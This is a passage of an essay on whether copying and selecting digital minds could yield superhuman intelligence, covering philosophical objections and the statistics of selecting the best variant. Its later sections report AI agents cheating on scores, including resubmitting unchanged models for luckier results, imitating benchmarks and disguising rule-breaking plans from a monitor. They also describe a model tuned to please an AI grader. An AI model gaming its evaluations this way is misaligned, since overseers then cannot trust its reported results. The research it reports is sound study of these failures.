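The novelist Greg Egan, some of whose fiction is about copied minds, takes a similar position himself. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he told the philosopher Russell Blackford that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He said his 1988 Amiga computer could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds, and that if we met aliens a billion years ahead of us, we could understand whatever they told us, given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

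*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the lower figure, a person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought by a human-sized mind.

Machines could do the work instead, but it isn't clear that anyone would then understand the thought. Readers discussing Deutsch's book online brought up Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by following written rules. One added that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without knowing what any of it was for. Another objected that Deutsch never equates running a program with understanding it, which is why he makes a separate claim about explainers. That seems correct, but it means his conclusion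 depends on that claim as well as on the well-established part of his argument, and the claim is much more speculative. A sceptical reader pointed out that if there were ideas no human could think of, no human could name one.

Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences among people. In one American survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of adults had such poor literacy that they couldn't total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difference so widespread must be one of software. Unless they had brain damage, those adults could learn to do it, but they would first have to acquire a whole intellectual culture. Patel then cited studies in which the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if upbringing causes the differences in IQ. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins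 alike because they respond to some trait that nobody has identified. This is possible, but Patel's explanation, that the twins have similar brains, is simpler.

Even if Deutsch is right about the twins, his answer supports Shulman's argument. If only upbringing and culture separate a pioneer of quantum computing from someone who can't fill in a form, their effect is enormous, and an experimenter who could rerun an education a thousand times from the same starting point would have plenty of variation to select from. Deutsch's theory implies that the rest of us could eventually understand the best-educated copy, but it sets no limit on how good she could become.

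### The gap between people and chimpanzees

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. A faster chimpanzee still wouldn't understand it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the same point about dogs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Walsh was arguing that faster hardware need not lead to an intelligence explosion, but his example also counts against the view that minds differ only in speed and memory. If a modest change in an ape's brain made it possible to understand quantum theory, a further change might make it possible to understand things we can't imagine.

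Deutsch and Egan can answer that the chimpanzee is on the wrong side of a threshold and that everyone past it is equal. Deutsch goes as far as to say that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, because he guesses that it has enough memory. (He adds that doing this would be highly immoral.)

Hanson also appeals to a threshold. He thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once a species passes on discoveries well enough for them to accumulate, a small advantage in brains eventually becomes a huge advantage in ability. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that several modest improvements to the brain were enough, and that he could change his mind given evidence that human brains differ from other primates' in important architectural ways.

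Hanson's account considerably weakens the argument from chimpanzees. If most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture, nobody should expect another small improvement in brains to produce another gap of the same size. But it doesn't follow that human brains are the best possible. The first species to cross the threshold for accumulating culture would probably be only just past it, since it would start building a civilisation before evolution had time to improve its brain much further. People also differ greatly in what they can work out, even though they have all crossed that threshold.

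The comparison also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with the chimpanzee below us and the superhuman mind above. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence. If that model is wrong, selection might produce a mind far beyond us at geometry but hopeless at judging character. Such a mind could make discoveries that no human could, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability in practically every field.

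### Whether unlimited time and memory would be enough

Even if Deutsch is right that minds can differ only in speed and memory, it still matters how much extra speed and memory can achieve. Hutter, a computer scientist, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a virtual society of uploaded people and asks what would happen if it received more computing power.

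If extra computing power speeds up the people and their virtual surroundings equally, they will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. They think the same thoughts as before but finish them sooner by our clocks. If the power is used to add people, each person has no more of it than before, so individual intelligence stays bounded even if the algorithms improve. The society as a whole would invent things faster, and it might count as more intelligent in the way that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doesn't assume this, because he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part in them.

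If one person speeds up and her surroundings don't, however, she can think longer about each thing she observes, and her decisions should improve until she has got all she can from the available information. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. Many AI algorithms also give better answers the longer they run.

In chess, at least, enough speed and memory would produce superhuman play. A program could play perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game and choosing the best. A student could write this program in an afternoon, though no computer could finish running it in any reasonable time. With unlimited time and memory, it would beat any grandmaster without containing any deep ideas about chess.

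Hutter uses a measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well an agent would do across all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Because this measure has a maximum, intelligence could in theory approach a limit. If humans were already near it, faster minds would differ from us in little besides their speed and the information they had. Hutter doubts that we are, but says he can't rule it out. He also shows that whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the choice of scale. A rise in the score *I* from 0.9 to 0.999 is small, but it increases 1/(1 − *I*) from 10 to 1,000.

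Judged by results, a mathematician with a million years and unlimited paper would be superhuman, because she could prove theorems that nobody could prove in an ordinary lifetime. Whether she would think more deeply depends on what "memory" means. Paper gives her more storage, but it doesn't let her hold more in her head at once. Harald Striepe, a reader of Egan's interview, objected that grasping complex relationships takes enough working memory to model many things at the same time. If an idea makes sense only to someone who can hold fifty facts in mind at once, writing them all down may not be enough for her to understand it.

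Deutsch can reply that technology could also enlarge working memory. But enlarging an emulation's working memory would mean altering the emulated brain, which Shulman proposes to do by trial and error. On Deutsch's account, an emulation that could keep fifty facts in mind where we manage a handful would differ from us only in memory. It might still understand at a glance things that we could only check line by line.

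## The view that a mind cannot be copied into software

Hanson and Deutsch doubt that copying would produce deeper minds, but they accept that a human mind could run on a computer. Other philosophers and scientists reject that assumption. Some of their objections are about what a copied mind could do, and others only about whether it would feel anything.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, describes two views among people who think that consciousness requires biology. Some hold that computers will never match certain abilities of conscious animals. Others allow that a computer might do everything a frog, a dog or a person does, but insist that it would still have no experiences. Someone running a thousand copies of an emulated mathematician would soon notice if the copies lacked those abilities, but might never find out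 if they lacked only experience.

### Simulated storms and simulated minds

Searle argued that simulating a brain need not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues more precisely that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the real thing is itself a computation. Rain and digestion are not computations. Whether consciousness is one is disputed, so even a perfect simulation of a brain wouldn't settle the question.

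The usual reply uses a different example. A reader discussing *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, an online response to Seth, pointed out that a simulated calculator really does add. Proving theorems seems more like adding than raining, while being in pain may be more like being wet. Searle's point could therefore apply to consciousness but not to cognitive performance. Seth largely agrees, as he defines intelligence by what a system can do and writes that "sufficiently accurate simulations may count as realisations" of it.

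Seth's own view is a form of biological naturalism, which holds that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses its errors to improve the guesses. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and guesses about them serve mainly to keep the body in working order. Seth links emotions and moods to this regulation, and suggests that all other experience may rest on a basic feeling of being alive. Staying alive also involves every cell continually rebuilding itself, which a computer doesn't do.

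Even sympathetic readers have questioned how Seth reaches this conclusion. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but calls his reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer could in principle build them into a machine. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, are reasons to doubt that anyone can say convincingly which materials could support consciousness.

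Schwitzgebel argues more generally that if two creatures learned, talked, co-operated and planned equally well but only one was conscious, consciousness would seem to play no important part in psychology, which would be strange. He also thinks intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many different materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those built like us had experiences. He thinks these arguments leave biological naturalists with the burden of proof, though he doesn't regard either as a refutation.

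### Whether a brain's abilities depend on its material

In a philosophical version of Moravec's thought experiment, a surgeon replaces each neuron with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The patient's behaviour never changes, so it would be odd if her experience faded. The philosopher Ned Block replies that this argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on living tissue, it would fade as the tissue was replaced.

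Other critics say that silicon parts couldn't do what neurons do, which would affect a copy's performance. Seth describes several examples. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. A recent study suggests that neurons sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals from their own metabolism. If so, even the spike, which most models treat as the brain's basic signal, helps keep the cell alive.

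Seth also draws on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between mortal and immortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal because the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine and can still be run after any one machine fails. This takes energy, because computers have to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, which Seth takes as a sign that if they compute at all, their computations are mortal, meaning inseparable from the tissue that carries them out.

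Early experiments by Adrian Thompson show what an inseparable computation might look like. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to find configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some of these configurations relied on the distance between components and the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. If someone had copied only the settings to another chip in a warmer room, the copy might not have worked.

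These examples are good evidence that a connectome, or map of the brain's connections, wouldn't be enough to copy a mind, but they leave open whether a more detailed description would be. A simulation that included the chip's power supply and the temperature of the room could reproduce what the chip did, and a simulation of a brain could include nitric oxide and metabolism. The added detail would take more computing power, and Seth notes that digital simulations of continuous processes are generally inexact.

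How much that inexactness matters depends on whether there is a level of detail below which differences stop affecting what a brain does. Bridges have such a level, which is why engineers can build them without quantum mechanics, and computers have one by design. Evolution would not particularly have favoured brains with one. Researchers have begun to develop measures of how far a system's large-scale behaviour depends only on its large-scale state, so experiments may eventually answer the question. Seth also provocatively suggests that some biological forms of intelligence may always be impossible to simulate, but he doesn't identify a mental task that a simulation couldn't perform.

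### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose makes a stronger claim, that human understanding isn't computable. His best-known argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system *F*, made up of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, *F* can't prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see from outside *F* that it is consistent, and so knows something that a computer confined to *F* can't prove. He concludes that, since the same goes for any such system, her understanding can't consist in running one.

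If Penrose is right, an emulated mathematician would be worse at mathematics than the original, and no amount of selection among programs would close the gap.

The standard reply is that people can't see the consistency of every formal system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 panel with Penrose, that he is very confident the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The standard axioms of set theory also seem consistent to him, but he has no idea whether they would stay consistent if a certain very powerful axiom about infinite sets were added. He relies on trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from using the same unreliable methods. Turing gave much the same answer in 1950, when he observed that machines needn't be infallible because people aren't.

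Penrose could reply that a computer only outputs the statement that the axioms are consistent, while a mathematician truly sees that they are. Aaronson notes that the argument would then no longer be about mathematics, and Penrose might as well talk about the taste of a strawberry. The objection would be about what understanding feels like, and it would not limit what a program can prove.

At the panel, Penrose argued from evolution rather than from Gödel's theorem. He said that a procedure for generating mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given them a general capacity for understanding instead, which he holds is not algorithmic. It is plausible that selection favored a general capacity, but that capacity could itself be an algorithm, so his last step assumes what he set out to prove.

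Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have also proposed a physical mechanism, in which gravity alters quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Aaronson admires Penrose for naming a physical difference between brains and computers, whereas Searle only appeals to the brain's "causal powers". But Aaronson sees no compelling reason to think that any physical process is impossible for a computer to simulate to whatever precision we like. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right about the brain, people might build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. Those systems might be very intelligent, but they would not be ordinary software and might be impossible to copy.

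### Quantum detail and the no-cloning theorem

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considers whether established physics prevents anyone from copying a person exactly. Under the no-cloning theorem, no machine can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. Any two quantum states have an overlap *s*, which runs from 0, when a measurement can always tell them apart, to 1, when they are the same. As long as nothing outside disturbs a system, its evolution leaves overlaps unchanged. Now suppose that a machine could take any state and a blank and turn them into two copies of the state. Two inputs with overlap *s* would become two pairs with overlap *s* × *s*. Since the overlap can't change,

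*s* = *s*²

which is true only if *s* is 0 or 1. Computer files are safe to copy because a stored 0 and a stored 1 are fully distinguishable. Quantum states that partly overlap are not, so no machine can copy them all.

Quantum limits on copying would matter to minds only if the brain amplified quantum events. An event in one of a neuron's ion channels might determine whether the neuron fires, which might eventually change what the person does. A scanner couldn't perfectly copy the quantum state responsible. Quantum teleportation could move the state elsewhere, but only by destroying the original. Aaronson treats it as an open scientific question whether people can be copied, rewound and predicted as programs can, and he doesn't claim to know that brains depend on such states.

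Craig Gidney (2016), who writes about quantum computing, thinks that the no-cloning theorem alone doesn't settle whether a mind can be copied. Hidden quantum information matters only if it affects behaviour, and each effect reveals something about it. An observer who watched for long enough might be able to reconstruct it. A brain could resist this if it kept taking in new unknown states from outside, for example by becoming entangled with other brains.

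A useful copy probably needs much less than this. Aaronson allows that a digital "mockup" of a person might fool her friends for decades. An employer who wants another brilliant mathematician needs a copy with the same ability, even if it wouldn't write exactly the same sentences. People also keep their mathematical talent through coffee, head colds and a night's sleep, all of which change the brain far more than a single quantum event does. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the talent depends on more stable features of the brain. For Aaronson, the underlying question is whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a level such as neurons and synapses at which one could record everything relevant and treat the rest as noise.

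The theorem also applies only to the scanning step, where it might prevent a perfect capture of the brain. The resulting emulation would be an ordinary computer file, so the thousandth copy could be identical to the first even if the first differed slightly from the person scanned. The physicist Adrian Kent suggests in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that human identity might turn out to be uncopiable, perhaps for the same reason that unknown quantum states are. That would affect whether the copy is the same person, but it would not change the copy's mathematical ability.

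### Bodies and surroundings

Another objection comes from researchers in embodied cognitive science, who hold that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. Many of them reject the comparison between brains and computers altogether. An emulation of the brain alone would have no heartbeat, no hands and nobody to talk to, so it might think badly or go mad.

An emulation would therefore need a body and a world. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allows for simulating both. Kent considers how much world a completely isolated emulation would need for its life to be worth living. The emulation would need to have what seemed to it like dealings with other people, and he wonders whether anyone could simulate those people convincingly without emulating them too. His fallback is to emulate a whole community. A selection programme wouldn't need this much, because its emulations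 needn't be isolated. An emulated lawyer could talk to living clients over a video link and share an office with other emulations.

Whether a mind needs a body is harder to assess. People with almost complete paralysis have done first-rate intellectual work, so thought doesn't require constant movement. But their hearts still beat and hormones still reach their brains, and Seth argues that these internal signals matter more than movement. An emulation might need a fairly detailed simulation of them to stay sane and motivated. Each copy would then require more computation, but the objection doesn't imply that simulating these signals would be impossible.

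Embodiment has less force as an objection to AI systems. Seth accepts that language models reproduce aspects of human language with only a caricature of the processes that produce it in people. Schwitzgebel notes that computers are still not particularly good at acting in real time in a complicated physical world, but he thinks the trend suggests that they may become good at it. He points out that if frogs are conscious, anyone who says that computers lack some ability essential to consciousness must hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog in that ability.

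### The functionalist answer

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on its organisation, meaning how its internal states affect one another, respond to inputs and produce behaviour. On this view, the system's material matters only if it interferes with that organisation. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough for a mind. If they are correct, a sufficiently faithful emulation would have a mind in the full sense, and would be conscious.

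The case for copying and selection does not depend on this theory. Shulman writes that emulations similar enough to us in function "could substitute for humans in almost any cognitive task", whether or not we think they have mental states.

This weaker position still needs an argument that emulations would behave as brains do. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He reasons that since physical processes can be simulated as closely as we like, we will eventually be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how people behave.

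A critic might reply that human thinking depends partly on consciousness, so an emulation without it would think less well. Seth allows that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness. But if consciousness affects what people say and write, it presumably does so by affecting what their neurons do, and an accurate emulation would reproduce that activity. The critic could still argue that something non-physical affects the brain in ways no machine can imitate. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most important remaining objection. He is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but sees little evidence that it affects neurons in ways nobody could emulate.

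Most specialists who have given an opinion think that computers could be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined "digital mind" more narrowly than this report does, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The 66 people who answered gave a median probability of 90 per cent that such systems are possible in principle. The mean was 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100. The median probability that anyone will ever create one was 73 per cent, and only eight participants put it below 50.

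Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important, so these figures are a poor guide to what philosophers or neuroscientists in general believe. The participants' reasons are more informative. Many linked experience to functional organisation, while sceptics questioned that link or suggested that experience might require a biological substrate. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first AI system with that capacity to be based on machine learning.

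### Which objections would block superhuman cognition

Penrose's claim, if true, would be the most serious objection to superhuman digital minds. If no program can match human mathematical understanding, copying and selecting programs will never produce a mathematician better than the best human, whether the programs began as brain scans or as AI models. A non-physical influence on the brain would also rule out emulation, but it would rule out superhuman AI only if high intelligence always required it.

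If human abilities depend on living tissue in ways that no affordable simulation can capture, emulations will be less able than the people they came from. This would not affect AI systems that don't reproduce anyone's brain, and selection could still work on them. The need for a body would probably make emulations more expensive but not less able. Searle's objection, and Seth's as far as it concerns consciousness, could be correct without making digital minds any worse at intellectual work such as writing proofs.

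The no-cloning theorem would block the process only if exceptional ability itself depended on an unknown quantum state. In that case, engineers might build a mind better than any human's but be unable to copy it once they had selected it.

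## How much better the best copy is and whether a test can find it

If people can copy digital minds, and some alterations improve them, the case for selection depends partly on how much better than the original the best altered copy is likely to be. A short formula gives a rough estimate for an experimenter who, for example, alters a thousand copies of a mathematician and keeps the best. It also shows that a better test can improve the result more than an enormous number of extra copies.

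### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Give the original mathematician a score of zero, and score each variant by how many points better or worse it is at mathematics. Call the average variant's score *m*. Call the spread of the scores *s*, measured as a standard deviation, so that about two-thirds of the variants lie within *s* points of the average. The experimenter can't observe ability directly, but she has a test whose results correlate with ability to some degree *r*, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a worthless one. If she tests *n* variants and keeps the top scorer, its expected ability is

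*m* + *r* · *s* · *a*(*n*)

Here *a*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

On average, the top scorer among *n* variants scores *a*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, but its ability is only *r* times as far above the mean, because part of a very high score is luck or a knack for the test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is also why the children of very tall parents are usually a little shorter than their parents. The formula multiplies *r* × *a*(*n*) by *s* to convert it to points, then adds *m* to account for the average effect of an alteration.

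Shulman expects most alterations to a brain to do harm, so suppose the average variant is 10 points worse than the original, with a spread of 5 points. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Variants tested | *a*(*n*) | Expected result, perfect test | Expected result, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −7.2 | −8.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −2.3 | −6.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +2.5 | −3.7 |
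| 1,000 | 3.24 | +6.2 | −1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | +14.3 | +2.2 |

With a perfect test, the best of a thousand variants is about 6 points better than the original. With the weaker test, the top scorer is about 2 points worse than the original. To get a top scorer better than the original, the experimenter needs 28 variants with the perfect test and about 18,000 with the weaker one. The weaker test does this poorly even though, with *r* = 0.5, it picks the better of two randomly chosen variants two times in three.

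More generally, the top scorer beats the original on average only if *r* · *a*(*n*) is larger than the average harm divided by the spread. In the example that ratio is 2. If it were 6, even a billion variants and a perfect test would not guarantee a gain, because *a*(*n*) for a billion is about 6.1, barely above 6.

The formula assumes that ability and test results both follow a bell curve. That is reasonable if each variant combines many small changes, whose effects add up and partly cancel, but less so if each has one large change. The best of a thousand variants would be much further ahead than the table suggests if one alteration in a thousand produced an enormous gain, and less far ahead if brains are close to some physical limit. Nobody has altered a human brain emulation, so nobody knows which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

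### More rounds or more copies

The table also shows that *a*(*n*) grows slowly. It roughly doubles from ten variants to a thousand, then increases by only half from a thousand to a million. When *n* is large, *a*(*n*) is slightly below √(2 ln *n*), which hardly grows. A firm that can test a billion copies therefore has a much smaller advantage over a firm that can test a thousand than one might expect.

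Selecting in several rounds can gain more than selecting once, with far fewer copies. Suppose the experimenter takes the winner of her first thousand, makes a thousand new variants of it and selects again. If each round gains as much as the first, her template is 12.4 points better than the original after two rounds and 18.6 points better after three. A single round of a million copies gains 14.3 points.

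This works only if each round adds new variation that the copies inherit. Exact copies of the first winner don't differ in ability, so the experimenter has to alter them again, and the new alterations have to help a mind that already has the old ones. Copies don't inherit a winner's luck on the test, so *r* should be the test's correlation with lasting ability.

Useful alterations may also become rarer. If the spread fell from 5 points to 3 while the average alteration still lowered performance by 10, the best of a thousand copies would be slightly worse than the template, and progress would stop even with a perfect test. Such a test would let the experimenter notice this, keep the old template and lose only time.

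An experimenter with a poor test might not notice that the copies were getting worse. Suppose the weaker test scores copies on the same scale as ability, but with enough random error to bring *r* down to 0.5. On average, the top scorer of a thousand copies will then appear 22 points better than the template but actually be 2 points worse. If she trusted the scores, she would use that copy as the next template and repeat the process. After ten rounds, the template would be about 19 points worse than the original, but the recorded gains would total more than 200 points.

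She can protect herself by allowing for regression to the mean. A variant that scored 30 would be 40 points above the average variant on the test but only about 10 points above it in ability, which would make it level with the template. So she should adopt a winner only if it scores more than 30, which will happen in about one in 32 batches of a thousand.

A better remedy is to test every variant several times and average the results, since random errors tend to cancel. Three tests would raise *r* from 0.5 to about 0.71, and nine would raise it to about 0.87. With nine tests each, the best of a thousand variants would be about 4 points better than the original. An experimenter who tested each variant only once would need about fifty million variants to gain as much. Tests of hard intellectual work may be long and expensive, but running nine thousand would still cost less than running fifty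 million.

### The same sum for human embryos

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made a similar calculation for human embryos in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. A couple using in vitro fertilisation could produce several embryos, have their genes read and implant the one with the best predicted score for a trait. They estimated that choosing the best of two embryos might add about 4 IQ points, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24.

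The formula gives almost exactly these figures if *m* is 0, *r* is 1 and *s* is 7.5 points. Embryos are compared with the average embryo of the same parents, so *m* is 0 by definition. There is also no reason to expect the average embryo to be damaged, because embryos reshuffle genes that already work in their parents. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If genes account for about half of the variance, and about half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings, the spread among a couple's embryos, *s*, is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 7.5. Choosing the best of two embryos then gains 4.2 points, and choosing the best of a thousand gains 24.3.

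These gains require a perfect genetic test, and the tests available in 2014 were far from perfect. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists studies in which people's genes predicted only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence or education. At 2 per cent, *r* is about 0.2, and the best of ten embryos would gain about 2 points, compared with 11.5 with a perfect test.

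*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that the common genetic variants read by standard tests could explain at least 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores. It concludes that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain at most 9 points, close to the 9.4 given by the formula. Actual predictors have improved but still explain far less of the variance. By 2018, predictors based on genetic studies of more than a million people explained roughly 10 per cent of the variance in cognitive test scores. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.45 and a gain of about 5 points from ten embryos. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these predictors partly reflect the effect of family background, which siblings share.

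Even the full 24 points wouldn't make an average mind superhuman, since about one person in eighteen already has an IQ of 124 or more. Going further would take several rounds of selection, and *SRG 4* describes a proposal called iterated embryo selection that would fit many rounds into a single human generation. Sexual reproduction helps because each round shuffles the genes of two selected parents, creating new variation from genes that have already been through selection. Copying a brain emulation involves no such shuffling, so whoever copies it has to find new alterations.

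Readers of those notes also argued about whether the effects of genes add up. One objected that a variant's effect depends on the person's other variants, so a list of individually good ones could mislead. Others replied that simple addition explains most of the inherited variation, and cited a study in which about 9,500 variants accounted for 29 per cent of the differences in height between people. They seem to have the stronger case about genes. But sexual reproduction has long favoured genes that work in many combinations. An experimenter's alterations to a brain would not have been selected in that way, so their effects may not add up as well.

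The notes cite research showing that cognitive performance predicts later success at work even among students in the top 1 per cent for quantitative ability, so IQ tests are still informative well above the average. But the notes also say it is worth investigating how IQ relates to philosophical ability and to avoiding catastrophic mistakes. A programme aiming at Bostrom's kind of superintelligence would need a test that covered those too.

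### Selecting for the score instead of the ability

Averaging several results reduces random error but doesn't correct a fault that affects every result. Suppose an employer ranks variants of an emulated lawyer by the marks an examiner gives their briefs, and the examiner overrates confident prose. A variant whose alteration makes it more confident will score well however often it is tested. Its copies will inherit the confidence, and the next round will select for still more. Marks will rise from round to round, and the employer will find it hard to tell whether the arguments are improving.

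If confidence does no harm, selecting for it only wastes effort, since some of each winner's lead is still real legal ability. But a variant that spends its time polishing sentences may have stopped checking its citations, and then the briefs can get worse as their marks go up. The *r* that the employer measured on her first batch of ordinary variants would no longer apply, because the variants she is now comparing are all extremely good at pleasing the examiner.

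Large batches also make bugs in the test more dangerous. Suppose the program that marks the test has a bug that gives full marks to any variant that finds it. If one variant in 100,000 finds the bug, a batch of a thousand has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a variant, but a batch of a million will probably include about ten, and one of them will win. As batches grow, the expected gain in real ability rises slowly, while the chance that the winner only exploited the bug quickly approaches certainty. Cleverer variants would presumably also find the bug more often.

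AI developers already have this problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts at the research organisation Arcadia Impact to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and people who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

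A model can also learn to please an examiner during training. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

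### When the test is a good one

A large experiment from August 2026 shows that selection on a score can nevertheless work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken belief and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The procedure was variation and selection, though it selected for better conduct rather than higher intelligence.

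Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, and a monitoring program checked its code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared a leaderboard and could reuse the code behind any entry, so later attempts built on earlier ones. They tried between 150 and 220 methods for most of the failures.

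The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result each method closed. The best methods closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception, 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task), and only 26 per cent for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to exploit. They tested each method on three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero overall. They threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Varied benchmarks were essential to the result, because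 when the agents worked towards only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The experiment also included human competitors, but the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues point out. The same effect makes the top scorer in the table look better than it is.

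Some of the agents exploited that effect deliberately. A check of 1,601 methods found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, though its method was already good. In other cases agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules, but none of those reached the top three. The monitor could detect only cheating it recognised, and the researchers note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid the monitor.

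The agents also explored less widely than the number of attempts suggests. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique from a well-known earlier paper, so the spread in the formula was small. In a further experiment that allowed only ideas another model judged to be novel, the scores were as good or better. But in a separate audit that tested the trained models in adversarial conversations, the novel method did much better than the usual one for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

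A weaker model has already improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. So the selector can be less capable than the model it is selecting, if the test is good enough. The same may be true in mathematics, since people can check proofs that they could never have found.

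Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project that also had a clear numerical target. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the project's agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers.

A clear target isn't always enough, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which leading AI models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models could measure their own progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. The problem seems to have been a lack of good variants rather than an inability to recognise them.

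### Judging work that nobody can mark

Much of the thinking that matters most can't be checked against a known answer. A physicist who chooses one research problem over another may not know for ten years whether she chose well, and may never find out what the other would have led to. Selection can produce better judgement of this kind only if someone or something can recognise it.

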